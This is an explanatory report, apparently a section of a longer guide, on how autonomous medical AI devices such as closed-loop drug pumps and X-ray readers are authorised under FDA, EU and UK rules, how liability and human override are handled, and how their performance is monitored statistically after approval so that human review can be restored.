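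FDA lists three ways to use mathematical models. Analytical assessment examines the controller's equations, for instance to see whether the pressure would settle or swing. Entirely virtual testing runs the control software on a simulated patient with simulated equipment. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects some of the real equipment to a simulated patient, which can expose a delayed command or lost message that a fully virtual test left out. These tests can support the claim that the pump handles faults too dangerous to test in people, as long as the simulated patient is realistic.

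Animal experiments test the controller on a living circulation. A team can cause a bleed to see how the pump responds, which partly makes up for the physiology missing from the simulator. But an anaesthetised pig hasn't spent a week in septic shock while on three other drugs, so a good result is weak evidence of how the controller will perform in the patients most likely to need the pump.

In human-factors tests, typical users carry out realistic tasks, such as starting the pump, understanding an alarm or taking over by hand. The nurse stands at the bedside in tests of a supervised pump, but for an autonomous pump she should be in another room with other patients and should have had no reason to think about the pump for hours. A developer therefore can't reuse the bedside results for an autonomous pump. Even a test under the right conditions is too short to show how quickly she will respond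 after six months without incident.

Clinical studies support claims about patients. A supervised trial can show that the pump controls pressure and that patients do well while staff are watching. To support a claim that the pump can run autonomously, the trial must also count the dangerous errors that staff corrected, or include a period when nobody was there to correct them.

FDA's advice on learned models is less settled. In January 2025, the agency published a draft guidance on what developers of AI-enabled devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, which covers documents FDA intends to publish if resources allow. General guidance on change control plans is on the higher-priority A-list, and guidance on surgical robots is still being developed. Developers can use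 the 2025 draft to anticipate FDA's questions, but can't treat it as settled policy.

### Can a change control plan include a step up in autonomy?

A learned model may need frequent updates, and a new submission for each would be slow. A predetermined change control plan lets a developer get certain future changes authorised in advance. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current final guidance for AI. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that an earlier final version widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general.

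According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the plan should list specific, limited and verifiable changes and state whether they happen automatically or by hand, and whether they apply everywhere or only at some sites. If a change is not in the plan, or fails the plan's tests, the developer needs to make a new submission.

A change control plan resembles the gates described earlier, but a planned change must keep the device within its intended use, as RAPS's *FDA issues much-anticipated PCCP draft guidance* reports. This is the main obstacle to including a rule such as "after 3,000 patients without a dangerous error, stop requiring a nurse's approval". The legal-news site JD Supra, summarising FDA's 2024 draft on change control plans for devices generally, says that changes go too far if, for example, they require new clinical data or add a new patient population.

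The table applies these rules to the norepinephrine pump. Its answers are inferences, because FDA has published no ruling on such a case and lets the division reviewing each device decide which changes belong in a plan.

| Proposed change | Likely to fit a plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model to hold pressure closer to target, with the same dose limits | Yes | The use is unchanged, and the plan can set the test and the pass mark |
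| Accept signals from another make of pressure sensor | Often | FDA's guidance allows for wider input compatibility |
| Raise the largest step that needs no approval from 20% to 25% | Uncertain | It depends on the authorised wording and on whether existing data cover larger steps |
| Stop requiring a nurse to approve changes | Rarely | Supervision is usually part of the intended use, and the change needs new clinical data |
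| Use the pump in children | No | It adds a patient population |

The more realistic course for a developer is to market the supervised device, collect its decisions and any corrections to them, and file a new submission for autonomous use when the evidence is strong enough. FDA took a similar approach with Sedasys when it specified the two studies that could lead to lifting the requirement for an anaesthesia professional on site. A developer could also try to get round the limit by seeking authorisation for autonomous use at the start and switching it on in stages, which would keep the later steps within the intended use. However, FDA would want the evidence for unsupervised operation before authorising any autonomous use, so the developer would gain little.

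According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had authorised plans through all three main routes but had not authorised any adaptive AI devices, which modify themselves.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, so its output is harder to test than a dose or a yes-or-no answer. On 18 August 2026 FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether FDA already has the legal authority for the approaches discussed. The paper would not cover a norepinephrine pump with a learned controller that isn't generative, but it could cover a chatbot that renews prescriptions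 if FDA considered the chatbot a device.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices rates risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The examples below come from the paper, as reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

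| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust background insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke |

Whether software acts autonomously or only gives advice therefore doesn't by itself determine whether it belongs in the highest-risk corner. A firm instruction is just as directive with "talk to your doctor" added. The axes would separate vitamins from blood thinners, which Utah's original agreement with Doctronic treated alike.

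FDA is also considering what happens when software refers patients to a clinician too seldom or too often. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the harms of referring too often as unnecessary care, wasted resources, patient anxiety and, over time, less trust. If FDA weighs these harms, a developer could not make a device look safe simply by having it refer nearly everyone.

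The paper models its approach to testing on how medicine examines and credentials doctors. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a range of abilities and then watch the candidate practise. The law firm WSGR describes a similar sequence for devices. Benchmarks, which are reusable sets of test cases, would first measure safety, clinical proficiency and how consistent performance is across different conditions. Software that plans and carries out several steps on its own would also be tested on, for example, whether it stops for a human check before an irreversible action. The developer has to test the finished product, because prompts, safeguards and the user interface can change how the underlying model behaves.

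"Clinical confirmation" would follow, with the amount of evidence depending on the risk. Innolitics lists five approaches in order of rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
- shadow deployment, which is another name for silent mode
- consultations with actors trained to play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, sometimes randomised

Actors are a useful addition to the stages described earlier because they can hold back a symptom, such as a fainting spell, until asked about it, which tests whether a chatbot asks. The paper also recommends that the people who judge the answers be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Doctronic's published results would not meet that standard because they came from doctors working with the company.

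The analogy with doctors is weaker on rare errors. A dangerous gap in a newly licensed doctor's knowledge affects her own patients, and colleagues with different training may notice it, whereas a fault in a model can affect every hospital that uses it on the same day. A benchmark also has to be large to provide much evidence about rare harm. FDA asks how developers should choose sample sizes when a study isn't designed around a traditional measure of effectiveness, and the zero-failure calculation is one possible answer.

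The choice of comparator matters too. For open-ended answers, the paper suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or a typical clinician in practice. It also raises the question of whether some devices should be compared with the care patients would get without them, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. That comparison could justify autonomous screening in a clinic with no specialist, but the case for it would remain weak in a teaching hospital. WSGR adds that FDA may evaluate the human and the AI together. This makes sense for software that advises a doctor, but the result can't support autonomy because the score includes the doctor's corrections.

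### Objections to the paper

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and device companies all commented.

Business groups broadly accept the two axes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports them but calls for refinements, and asks FDA not to count software outside the legal definition as a device. The Chamber warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. Although it lobbies for faster approval, it also wants patient safety and clinician oversight to be central to the design.

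The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's discussion paper doesn't explain how the two axes relate to Classes I to III, or how much evidence each region of the chart requires. A company can place its chatbot on the chart and still not know whether it needs 300 cases or 30,000. Covington adds that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance years later, so formal policy on generative AI could take just as long.

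Some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and worry about confusion between regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. FDA regulates products, while states license the people who practise medicine. The competency approach may make this problem worse, because the more FDA's test resembles a licensing exam, the more easily a company can argue, as Doctronic does, that its software practises medicine and falls under state regulation. FDA may need new legislation to settle the matter.

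Innolitics argues strongly that FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This may be the most consequential issue in the paper. A study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and small companies can pay for monitoring out of sales. Innolitics sells consulting services to these companies, which may bias its view, but the argument has merit for errors that are rare, visible and reversible. It is much weaker for a device that could kill someone before monitoring detects a pattern. If a clinician still reviews each decision in the early months, a developer can get much of the benefit of this approach without exposing patients to the uncertainty.

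### Patients who get the device before authorisation

FDA is already testing a limited form of that exchange in its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. A US manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before marketing, while the manufacturer collects data from real patients. The pilot works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment programme for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

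The rules exclude most of the devices discussed so far. A product must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, and must not have the potential for serious risk to patients. The manufacturer should propose performance goals, a statistical plan and regular reports, and FDA expects the manufacturer to apply for authorisation eventually. Manufacturers may also ask for relief from the rules on informed consent and ethics review. Patients may therefore not know that they are helping to test the product, which makes the requirement for low risk especially important.

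FDA named the glucose-sensor company Dexcom as the first participant in its TEMPO pilot in July 2026. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated how effective the pilot devices are for these uses. Cadence, which manages blood pressure remotely, followed in August. MedTech Dive later reported two more participants, Limbic and SonderMind. Limbic's AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, overseen by a clinician.

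Cadence's HypertensionOS comes closest to the handover studied here. Patients measure their blood pressure at home, and the software proposes starting a drug or changing a dose. A clinician, usually a nurse practitioner, then decides. According to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health, Cadence's technology uses generative AI. Innolitics, however, reads the published intended use as describing a fixed treatment protocol with rule-based safety checks. Both could be right if the product uses generative AI for other tasks, but the dosing rules matter most for safety.

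In an earlier study of 23,638 patients in Cadence's care programme, the share with blood pressure at goal rose from 21.5% to 36.6%. The study had no control group, so some of these patients might have improved anyway. Because Cadence's clinicians made the decisions, the results are evidence for the service rather than for the software acting alone.

The pilot could produce much better evidence. Cadence reports that its clinicians make about 24,000 medication changes a year. If the software proposed changes at that pace, it would produce 2,995 proposals in six to seven weeks. Independent reviewers could judge a large sample without seeing the clinician's decisions and estimate how many proposals would have been dangerous. Several changes in one patient would still not count as independent cases. If Cadence reports only patients' final blood pressure, the pilot will measure how well software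 and clinicians work together, but not how often the software makes dangerous errors. The clinicians also work for the company that makes the software, so Innolitics suggests tracking override rates and independent audits.

### Europe, Britain and international principles

European device law depends less on whether a clinician is watching. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a therapeutic device whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines the patient's treatment belongs to Class III, the highest class. The regulation lists closed-loop systems and automatic defibrillators as examples. A closed-loop norepinephrine pump would therefore be in Class III even with a nurse supervising it, so ending supervision couldn't raise its class. The manufacturer would still need clinical evidence for the unsupervised use, and a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses devices)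 would examine that evidence. Software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment falls into Class IIa, IIb or III, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes most AI devices that need assessment by a notified body. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, in a way that suits its risk, autonomy and setting. They should understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and be able to disregard or override its output and stop the system safely.

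Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A hospital could let the pump change its own rate and probably wouldn't have to watch it continuously, as long as someone could notice a problem and intervene. A device that couldn't be stopped would be hard to reconcile with the article, and a stop button that nobody could reach in time would fit the article's wording better than its purpose.

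The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028, and the following month it proposed moving medical devices into the part of the Act where most of the duties don't apply directly. A developer planning a handover in Europe needs to track both proposals, since they could change whether and when Article 14 applies to its device.

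Britain's regulator, the MHRA, has worked through such problems with companies in its AI Airlock, a programme that tests how existing rules apply to new AI devices before the rules change. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, US and UK officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which the FDA, the EU and the MHRA take part, published principles for machine learning in 2025. Under one of them, developers should focus on the performance of the human and the AI as a team. That is a good test of supervised operation, but moving to autonomous control also requires results for the device alone.

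### What clinicians want before they step back

Doctors tend to ask for more oversight of AI. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed nearly 1,200 US physicians in late 2024, and 47% ranked increased oversight as the regulatory step most needed to raise their trust in AI tools. The question covered AI in general, including software that drafts notes, so the result doesn't show what would persuade a doctor to stop reviewing a device's decisions.

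In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing and surveillance. Models have improved enormously since then, but the objection was partly about the checks around the software, which have improved more slowly. In the 2025 debate on chest X-rays, Warren Gefter still named the lack of real-time drift detection as an obstacle to autonomy.

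Local validation is a recurring demand. The American College of Radiology asks imaging departments in its recognition scheme to test an AI product on their own patients before using it, and to keep monitoring it. A national authorisation can't replace this step, as the infant-kidney model showed when its performance fell to chance level in its silent trial. Small hospitals may lack the cases or staff for a good local test, so requiring every hospital to run its own could restrict autonomous devices to large centres, where specialists are least scarce. Groups of similar hospitals could share the testing.

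Clinicians also have reason to want trials that measure patients' outcomes, since neither the largest ventilation trial nor the trial of automatic oxygen control in preterm infants found a clear benefit in its main outcome. An intensive-care doctor can reasonably ask for such a trial before letting a pump run unsupervised. However, a new trial for every update would be impractical. For low-risk decisions, such as renewing an antihistamine, a blinded review of enough cases may be sufficient.

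Being able to intervene is of little use to staff who lack the information and time to judge when to do so. Supervision therefore depends partly on staffing. A hospital may unofficially end supervision if it keeps the stop button but assigns the nurse ten other patients.

### Who is liable when nobody checked?

A clinician supervising the software may be liable for negligence if she approves a dangerous dose, even if the software proposed it and she had only seconds to decide. When the software acts autonomously, she may never see the decision. If she can still be sued for it, she will sensibly keep checking every case, and the hospital will save no time. Handover therefore requires clear liability for practical reasons as well as fairness.

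The AMA's policy is that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and must accept it, for example by carrying insurance and by saying so in their contracts. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts this liability for its eye-screening software. Accepting liability also gives a developer a financial reason to be honest about its error rate. A company that believes a dangerous error occurs once in 10,000 cases should find the insurance affordable, and one that refuses liability may be less confident than it claims in its marketing.

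Contracts can't settle every question of liability. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval bars many state-law claims against a device's manufacturer. An earlier ruling by the Court had left more room for claims over 510(k) devices. A patient harmed by an autonomous Class III device could therefore find it hard to sue the manufacturer, and would have no supervising clinician to sue. In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, and it requires an injured person to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

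FDA's discussion paper also raises a question about legal accountability. Digital Health Insights points out that it is unclear how this would fit with comparing a device to the average clinician. If a device matches the average clinician overall but makes an error that no competent clinician would make, its average performance does little for the patient, and a court may not accept it as a defence.

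### Must a person always be able to override?

Some people think that no amount of evidence can justify removing human control. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI in health states that people should remain in control of medical decisions. The Utah medical board opposes unreviewed prescription renewals partly because it considers renewal a matter for a doctor's judgement. One serious argument for keeping human control is that evidence covers only the conditions that testers thought of or happened to meet, while a person may recognise that something is wrong in an untested situation. The moral argument is that a patient should be able to ask someone to reconsider a decision and answer for it.

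The opposing view is that oversight must be justified like any other safeguard. Saurabh Jha's comparison of a chest X-ray with a blood count supports this view, as does the earlier calculation in which override did more harm than good. People already accept implanted defibrillators that act without permission.

People who want doctors to remain in control and people who want to end human review often mean different things by "override". The first group may accept a pump that changes its own rate if a nurse can stop it, and the second may not object to the stop button. Most of the practical dispute is then about how many decisions a person must check and how close that person must be, and evidence can help settle both questions.

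People still disagree about devices that perform better when nobody can interfere. If a trial showed that a pump caused fewer deaths with its manual controls locked, people who care only about outcomes would lock them, but people who value human control for its own sake would still object. No trial of the devices described here has shown this. Trials have usually shown that a device controls its target well while staff remain free to step in, which is no reason to take that freedom away. It may be a reason to step in less often, or to limit how people can step in, as the insulin pump's "Boost" button does.

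The table lists the claims in a handover and the evidence that would support each one. It combines what regulators and clinicians ask for with the methods developed earlier. No single regulator requires all of this evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The device does what its designers intended | Bench tests, analysis of the controller, and real equipment connected to a simulated patient | Accuracy on old records |
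| It copes with rare faults and unstable patients | Simulated faults, and animal tests where the body's response matters | A clean trial in stable patients |
| Staff can take over in time | Human-factors tests with the staffing and distances planned for autonomous use | Tests with a nurse at the bedside |
| It works at this hospital | A local silent trial, plus watched use for a closed-loop device | National authorisation |
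| It rarely makes dangerous errors when alone | Enough independent patients, with every corrected error counted and decisions reviewed blind | A low rate of harm or override under supervision |
| Patients do at least as well as under ordinary care | A randomised trial with outcomes that matter to patients | More time in the target range |
| Ending human review does no harm | A comparison of the same device with and without review, or a staged withdrawal with preset limits | A comparison of the supervised device with manual care |
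| An update is as safe as the version tested | The tests and pass marks in an authorised change control plan | The old version's record |
| Someone will answer for harm | Written terms that assign liability, backed by insurance | A clinician's name on decisions she never saw |

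## How is autonomy monitored and withdrawn after approval?

While radiologists report every chest X-ray, a hospital can compare each of the software's answers with a radiologist's at no extra cost. It loses that comparison for every film the software clears as normal on its own. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual discrepancy audits disappear too, because radiologists no longer report those films. A norepinephrine pump raises the same problem, since a nurse who has stopped watching it no longer makes the dose corrections that were the clearest sign of its errors.

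Hospitals have little experience to draw on when monitoring AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the monitoring of radiology AI as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. A Mayo Clinic team that has put 17 of its own algorithms into clinical use found few published accounts of how to monitor such algorithms (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*).

### Substitutes for human review

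| Evidence | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Days to weeks | Reviewers can miss the same things as the device |
| Extra audit of low-confidence cases | Days to weeks | Overstates the overall error rate and misses confident errors |
| Linked patient outcomes | Months to years | Omits patients treated elsewhere, and treatment can change the outcome |
| Sensor and input checks | Seconds to days | Flag harmless changes, and miss errors on normal-looking data |
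| Incident reports | Unpredictable | Cover only harm that someone noticed and linked to the device |

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the films the AI classified as normal. A hospital can mix these into the ordinary worklist so readers don't know which films are being audited. For a pump, reviewers should sample patients rather than single doses, because one patient's doses are not independent.

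Auditing low-confidence cases finds more errors per check than auditing at random. Suppose software makes ten errors in 2,000 decisions a month, and six of them fall among the 200 decisions with the lowest confidence scores. Checking 100 of those 200 each month would find an average of three errors a month, whereas checking 100 chosen at random from all 2,000 would find an average of one every two months. But the error rate in the low-confidence group is 3%, six times the overall rate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, warn that audits that target difficult cases can't measure average performance. The hospital still needs to check a random sample of the other 1,800 decisions, which contain the remaining four errors.

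Patient outcomes are known only much later. To evaluate Google's mammogram reader, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues followed women for 39 months after each scan (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). Outcome records can also be incomplete. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes monthly tracking of a model that predicts readmission to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and notes that this tracking may miss patients who went to a different hospital. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that if a model predicts a crisis and doctors prevent it, the prediction looks wrong.

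Checking for changes in the data is much faster than checking accuracy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) separates the two kinds of test because the correct answers needed to measure accuracy often come late, cost too much or never arrive. A hospital can check every day whether patients' ages, the make of scanner or the share of films the software clears has changed. If that share suddenly rises from 12% to 18%, someone should find out why, although the cause may be harmless.

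### How quickly an audit detects a change

Suppose AI software reads 2,000 X-rays a month and radiologists audit 5% of its decisions, or 100. If its error rate is 0.5%, they find an error about once every two months. If the rate rises to 2%, the software makes 40 errors a month instead of ten, but a month's audit still has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none of them.

Restoring review after a single error would cause frequent false alarms, because 39% of months would contain at least one error even at the old rate. If the hospital waits for three errors in one month, false alarms come only about once every six years, but detecting the rise takes three months on average.

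A cumulative-sum chart uses the same checks more efficiently because it carries evidence over from one month to the next. Such charts come from industrial quality control, and *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use these methods for medical AI. The score starts at zero. After each check,

new score = old score + 91 if the decision was wrong,

new score = old score − 1 if it was right, but never below 0.

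The two steps reflect how strongly each result points to the higher error rate. An error is four times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%, while a correct decision is only about 1.5% less likely. The ratio of the logarithms of these two changes is about 91. The hospital acts when the score reaches a threshold, which it must choose in advance.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms, at 0.5% | Average time to detect a rise to 2% |
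|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 1.1 months |
| 200 | 3 years | 2.1 months |
| 300 | 16 years | 3.2 months |

With a threshold of 200, the software would make about 80 errors between the rise in its error rate and the alarm, roughly 60 more than at the old rate. More auditing would shorten the delay. If radiologists checked 20% of decisions and used a threshold of 300, they would detect the rise in about three and a half weeks, with a false alarm every four years, but they would have to do 300 extra checks a month.

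Rare errors take much longer to detect. With 100 checks a month, a similar chart would need about ten months to detect a rise in the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. Random audits are therefore too slow to be the main protection for a device whose errors can kill, and the hospital has to rely more on performance bounds and immediate sensor checks.

Zhou and colleagues describe a sequential test as a bet against the device. For the X-ray reader, the auditor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 4 after each error and by 0.985 after each correct decision, and raises the alarm if it reaches 20. If the error rate is still 0.5% or lower, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks. With an ordinary significance test, repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm.

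The simple form of this bet reacts slowly to drift that starts late. After two years at the old rate, the stake would typically have shrunk to about 3 billionths, and the auditor would need about a year and a half of worse results to raise it to 20. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this because its score can't fall below zero. A hospital could use the bet after an update, since it knows when a change may have begun, and the chart for gradual drift. Zhou and colleagues developed versions of the bet that look for a change partway through monitoring.

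### Drift in deployed systems

Kelly and colleagues found drift while the mammogram reader was still in silent mode. They ran it at 12 London screening sites in 2023, using a threshold based on data from 2016. After about two weeks, it was recommending further tests for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The software still separated cancers from normal scans as well as before, so the team changed only the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

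The team could see the excess recalls within weeks because they could be counted without knowing who had cancer. Drift toward too few recalls would be harder to detect because it looks like efficiency. The 9,266 scans included only 73 cancers, so a few missed cases in one week could easily be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues also found that both the software's and the readers' results varied widely from week to week.

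New equipment can cause drift even when the AI hasn't changed. In the same team's older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer mammography machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* also found large differences between machines. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* reports that some breast cancer models generalised well after an update to ultrasound software, while others generalised poorly.

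A risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses for more than 5 million people shows why a hospital should find the cause of drift before it retrains a model. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among patients the score flagged as high-risk, the share who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the 2016 and 2020 scores, which added about 18,000 false positives. The study found no significant drift before 2019, and most of the changes in the patients' data came during the first year of the pandemic.

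Most of this drop occurred because the share of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the score still flagged the riskiest tenth. The flagged group therefore contained more false positives, even though it still included about 48% of the veterans who went into hospital or died. Kolla and colleagues also rebuilt the model without the inputs that had changed most, and it drifted just as much. An input check would have given a useful warning here, but the inputs it flagged would not have been the ones to fix.

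### How complete are adverse-event reports?

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to 823 AI devices. Nearly two-thirds concerned just two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter. These products are not necessarily worse than others, because their manufacturers may report more diligently.

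| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |
| Location of the event | 100% | 90% |

Only two of the reports recorded a death, and neither family blamed the device. The form's categories also fit drift poorly, because a model that has slowly become less accurate for one group of patients hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense.

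*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, lower rates than for other devices. This may be because AI devices are safer, but it may also be because people fail to recognise or report their errors. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* adds that regulators' databases have no specific codes for AI, which meant screening many reports by hand. According to *From model failure to system harm*, the records also have incomplete links between events and software versions, which makes it hard to tell whether an update caused a problem.

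A single well-described report can reveal a fault that would not appear in any audit sample. But a hospital should not treat the absence of reports as evidence that an autonomous device is safe.

### When to restore review, and for whom

Xu and colleagues treat autonomy as a permission that the hospital can revoke. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. For the X-ray reader, a cumulative score of 100 could trigger an investigation, and 200 could restore human review until the hospital has found the cause and retested the software.

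If the hospital knows how far a problem extends, it should withdraw autonomy only where the problem exists. The table gives sample rules.

| Signal | Where review returns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's sensor or image fails a quality check | That patient | The device, automatically |
| Errors cluster in one patient group | That group, at every site | The manufacturer, or a hospital for its own patients |
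| One hospital's score reaches the stop threshold, or its scanner changes | All patients at that hospital | The hospital's named clinical owner |
| Several sites find the same fault, or an unexplained error causes serious harm | Everyone using that version | The manufacturer, or the regulator if it does not act |

A manufacturer needs to monitor each site as well as the pooled data. Suppose 20 hospitals each audit 100 decisions a month, and the error rate rises from 0.5% to 2% at one of them. The pooled audit would find an average of 11.5 errors a month instead of 10, an increase too small to stand out. Separate charts for each hospital would detect the rise but produce more false alarms. With a threshold of 200 at every site, the 20 hospitals together would have about one false alarm every two months.

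In its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) places the legal duty to monitor on the manufacturer, but notes that the manufacturer may depend on hospitals for much of the data. Contracts should therefore require hospitals to share audit results and allow them to restore human review without the manufacturer's permission. A manufacturer loses money when it suspends its own product, so autonomous operation should stop automatically when the stop threshold is reached, and someone independent should approve the return to autonomy.

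### Keeping people ready to take over

A hospital can restore review only if it still has the staff to do it. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in the 2026 workshop warned that returning to care without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and workflows have adapted to it. At about three minutes per film, radiologists would need roughly 100 hours a month to read the 2,000 films the software had been handling. A hospital that has cut those hours would have to delay reports or ignore its stop rule.

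It could instead keep a contract with an outside reading service and practise by restoring full review on one randomly chosen day each month. Nash and colleagues suggest still giving radiologists some normal films, because readers who see only abnormal ones may lose their sense of what normal looks like. An intensive care unit has less time to find extra staff, so it should run no more autonomous pumps than its nurses could supervise at short notice.

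At home, there may be no clinician to take over, so the manufacturer can move the device to the most capable mode that the patient can still manage safely. For example, an insulin pump that needs no meal entries could return to requiring them, provided its user still knows how to enter them. A pump that is offline may not receive the instruction to switch modes, so its permission to run autonomously could expire unless the manufacturer renews it regularly. The expiry period must be long enough that an ordinary loss of connection doesn't disrupt treatment.

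An implanted defibrillator can't wait for human approval before it acts, and switching it off because of a software fault could be more dangerous than the fault. The realistic options are to restore an earlier version of the software or switch to simpler fixed settings, with closer remote monitoring and an early clinic visit. The developer should test the fixed settings before the first implant, because nobody will have time to design them during a recall.

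### Which updates need new testing?

The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its risk. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives the example of removing a clinician's confirmation, which may leave the model unchanged but affect the device's use and risk. Workshop participants considered small changes to a language model's instructions fairly low-risk, but thought switching to another version of the underlying model would usually fall outside a change control plan.

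The table suggests where a device should restart after common changes. Some of them would also need a new authorisation.

| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| Security patch, with identical output on stored cases | Autonomous operation, with extra audits at first |
| New confidence threshold or instructions | Silent mode, alongside the version in use |
| Retrained model or new underlying language model | Silent mode for an image reader, and silent mode followed by supervision for a pump |
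| New scanner or sensor, or an update to its software | Silent mode at the affected sites, with people making the decisions |
| Wider dose limits or a new patient group | Supervised operation, after simulation |

AI that reads medical images can often skip supervision after an update, because the new version can silently read the same films while the old one stays in use, and reviewers can check where the two disagree. An AI-controlled pump still needs supervision after an update because the new version has to be tested on the effects of its own doses.

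Small losses in sensitivity can also add up across updates. If each new version's sensitivity may be up to half a percentage point lower than the previous version's, ten acceptable updates could lower it by five points. The developer should therefore compare every version with the last one that went through full testing, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

IMDRF suggests releasing software to a few sites first and keeping the ability to return to an earlier version if an update is faulty. The earlier version is a safe fallback only if the conditions it was tested in still apply. If a hospital has since replaced its scanners, the earlier version may perform worse than the faulty update. Radiologists will then have to read the images until the hospital has tested a version that works with the new scanners.
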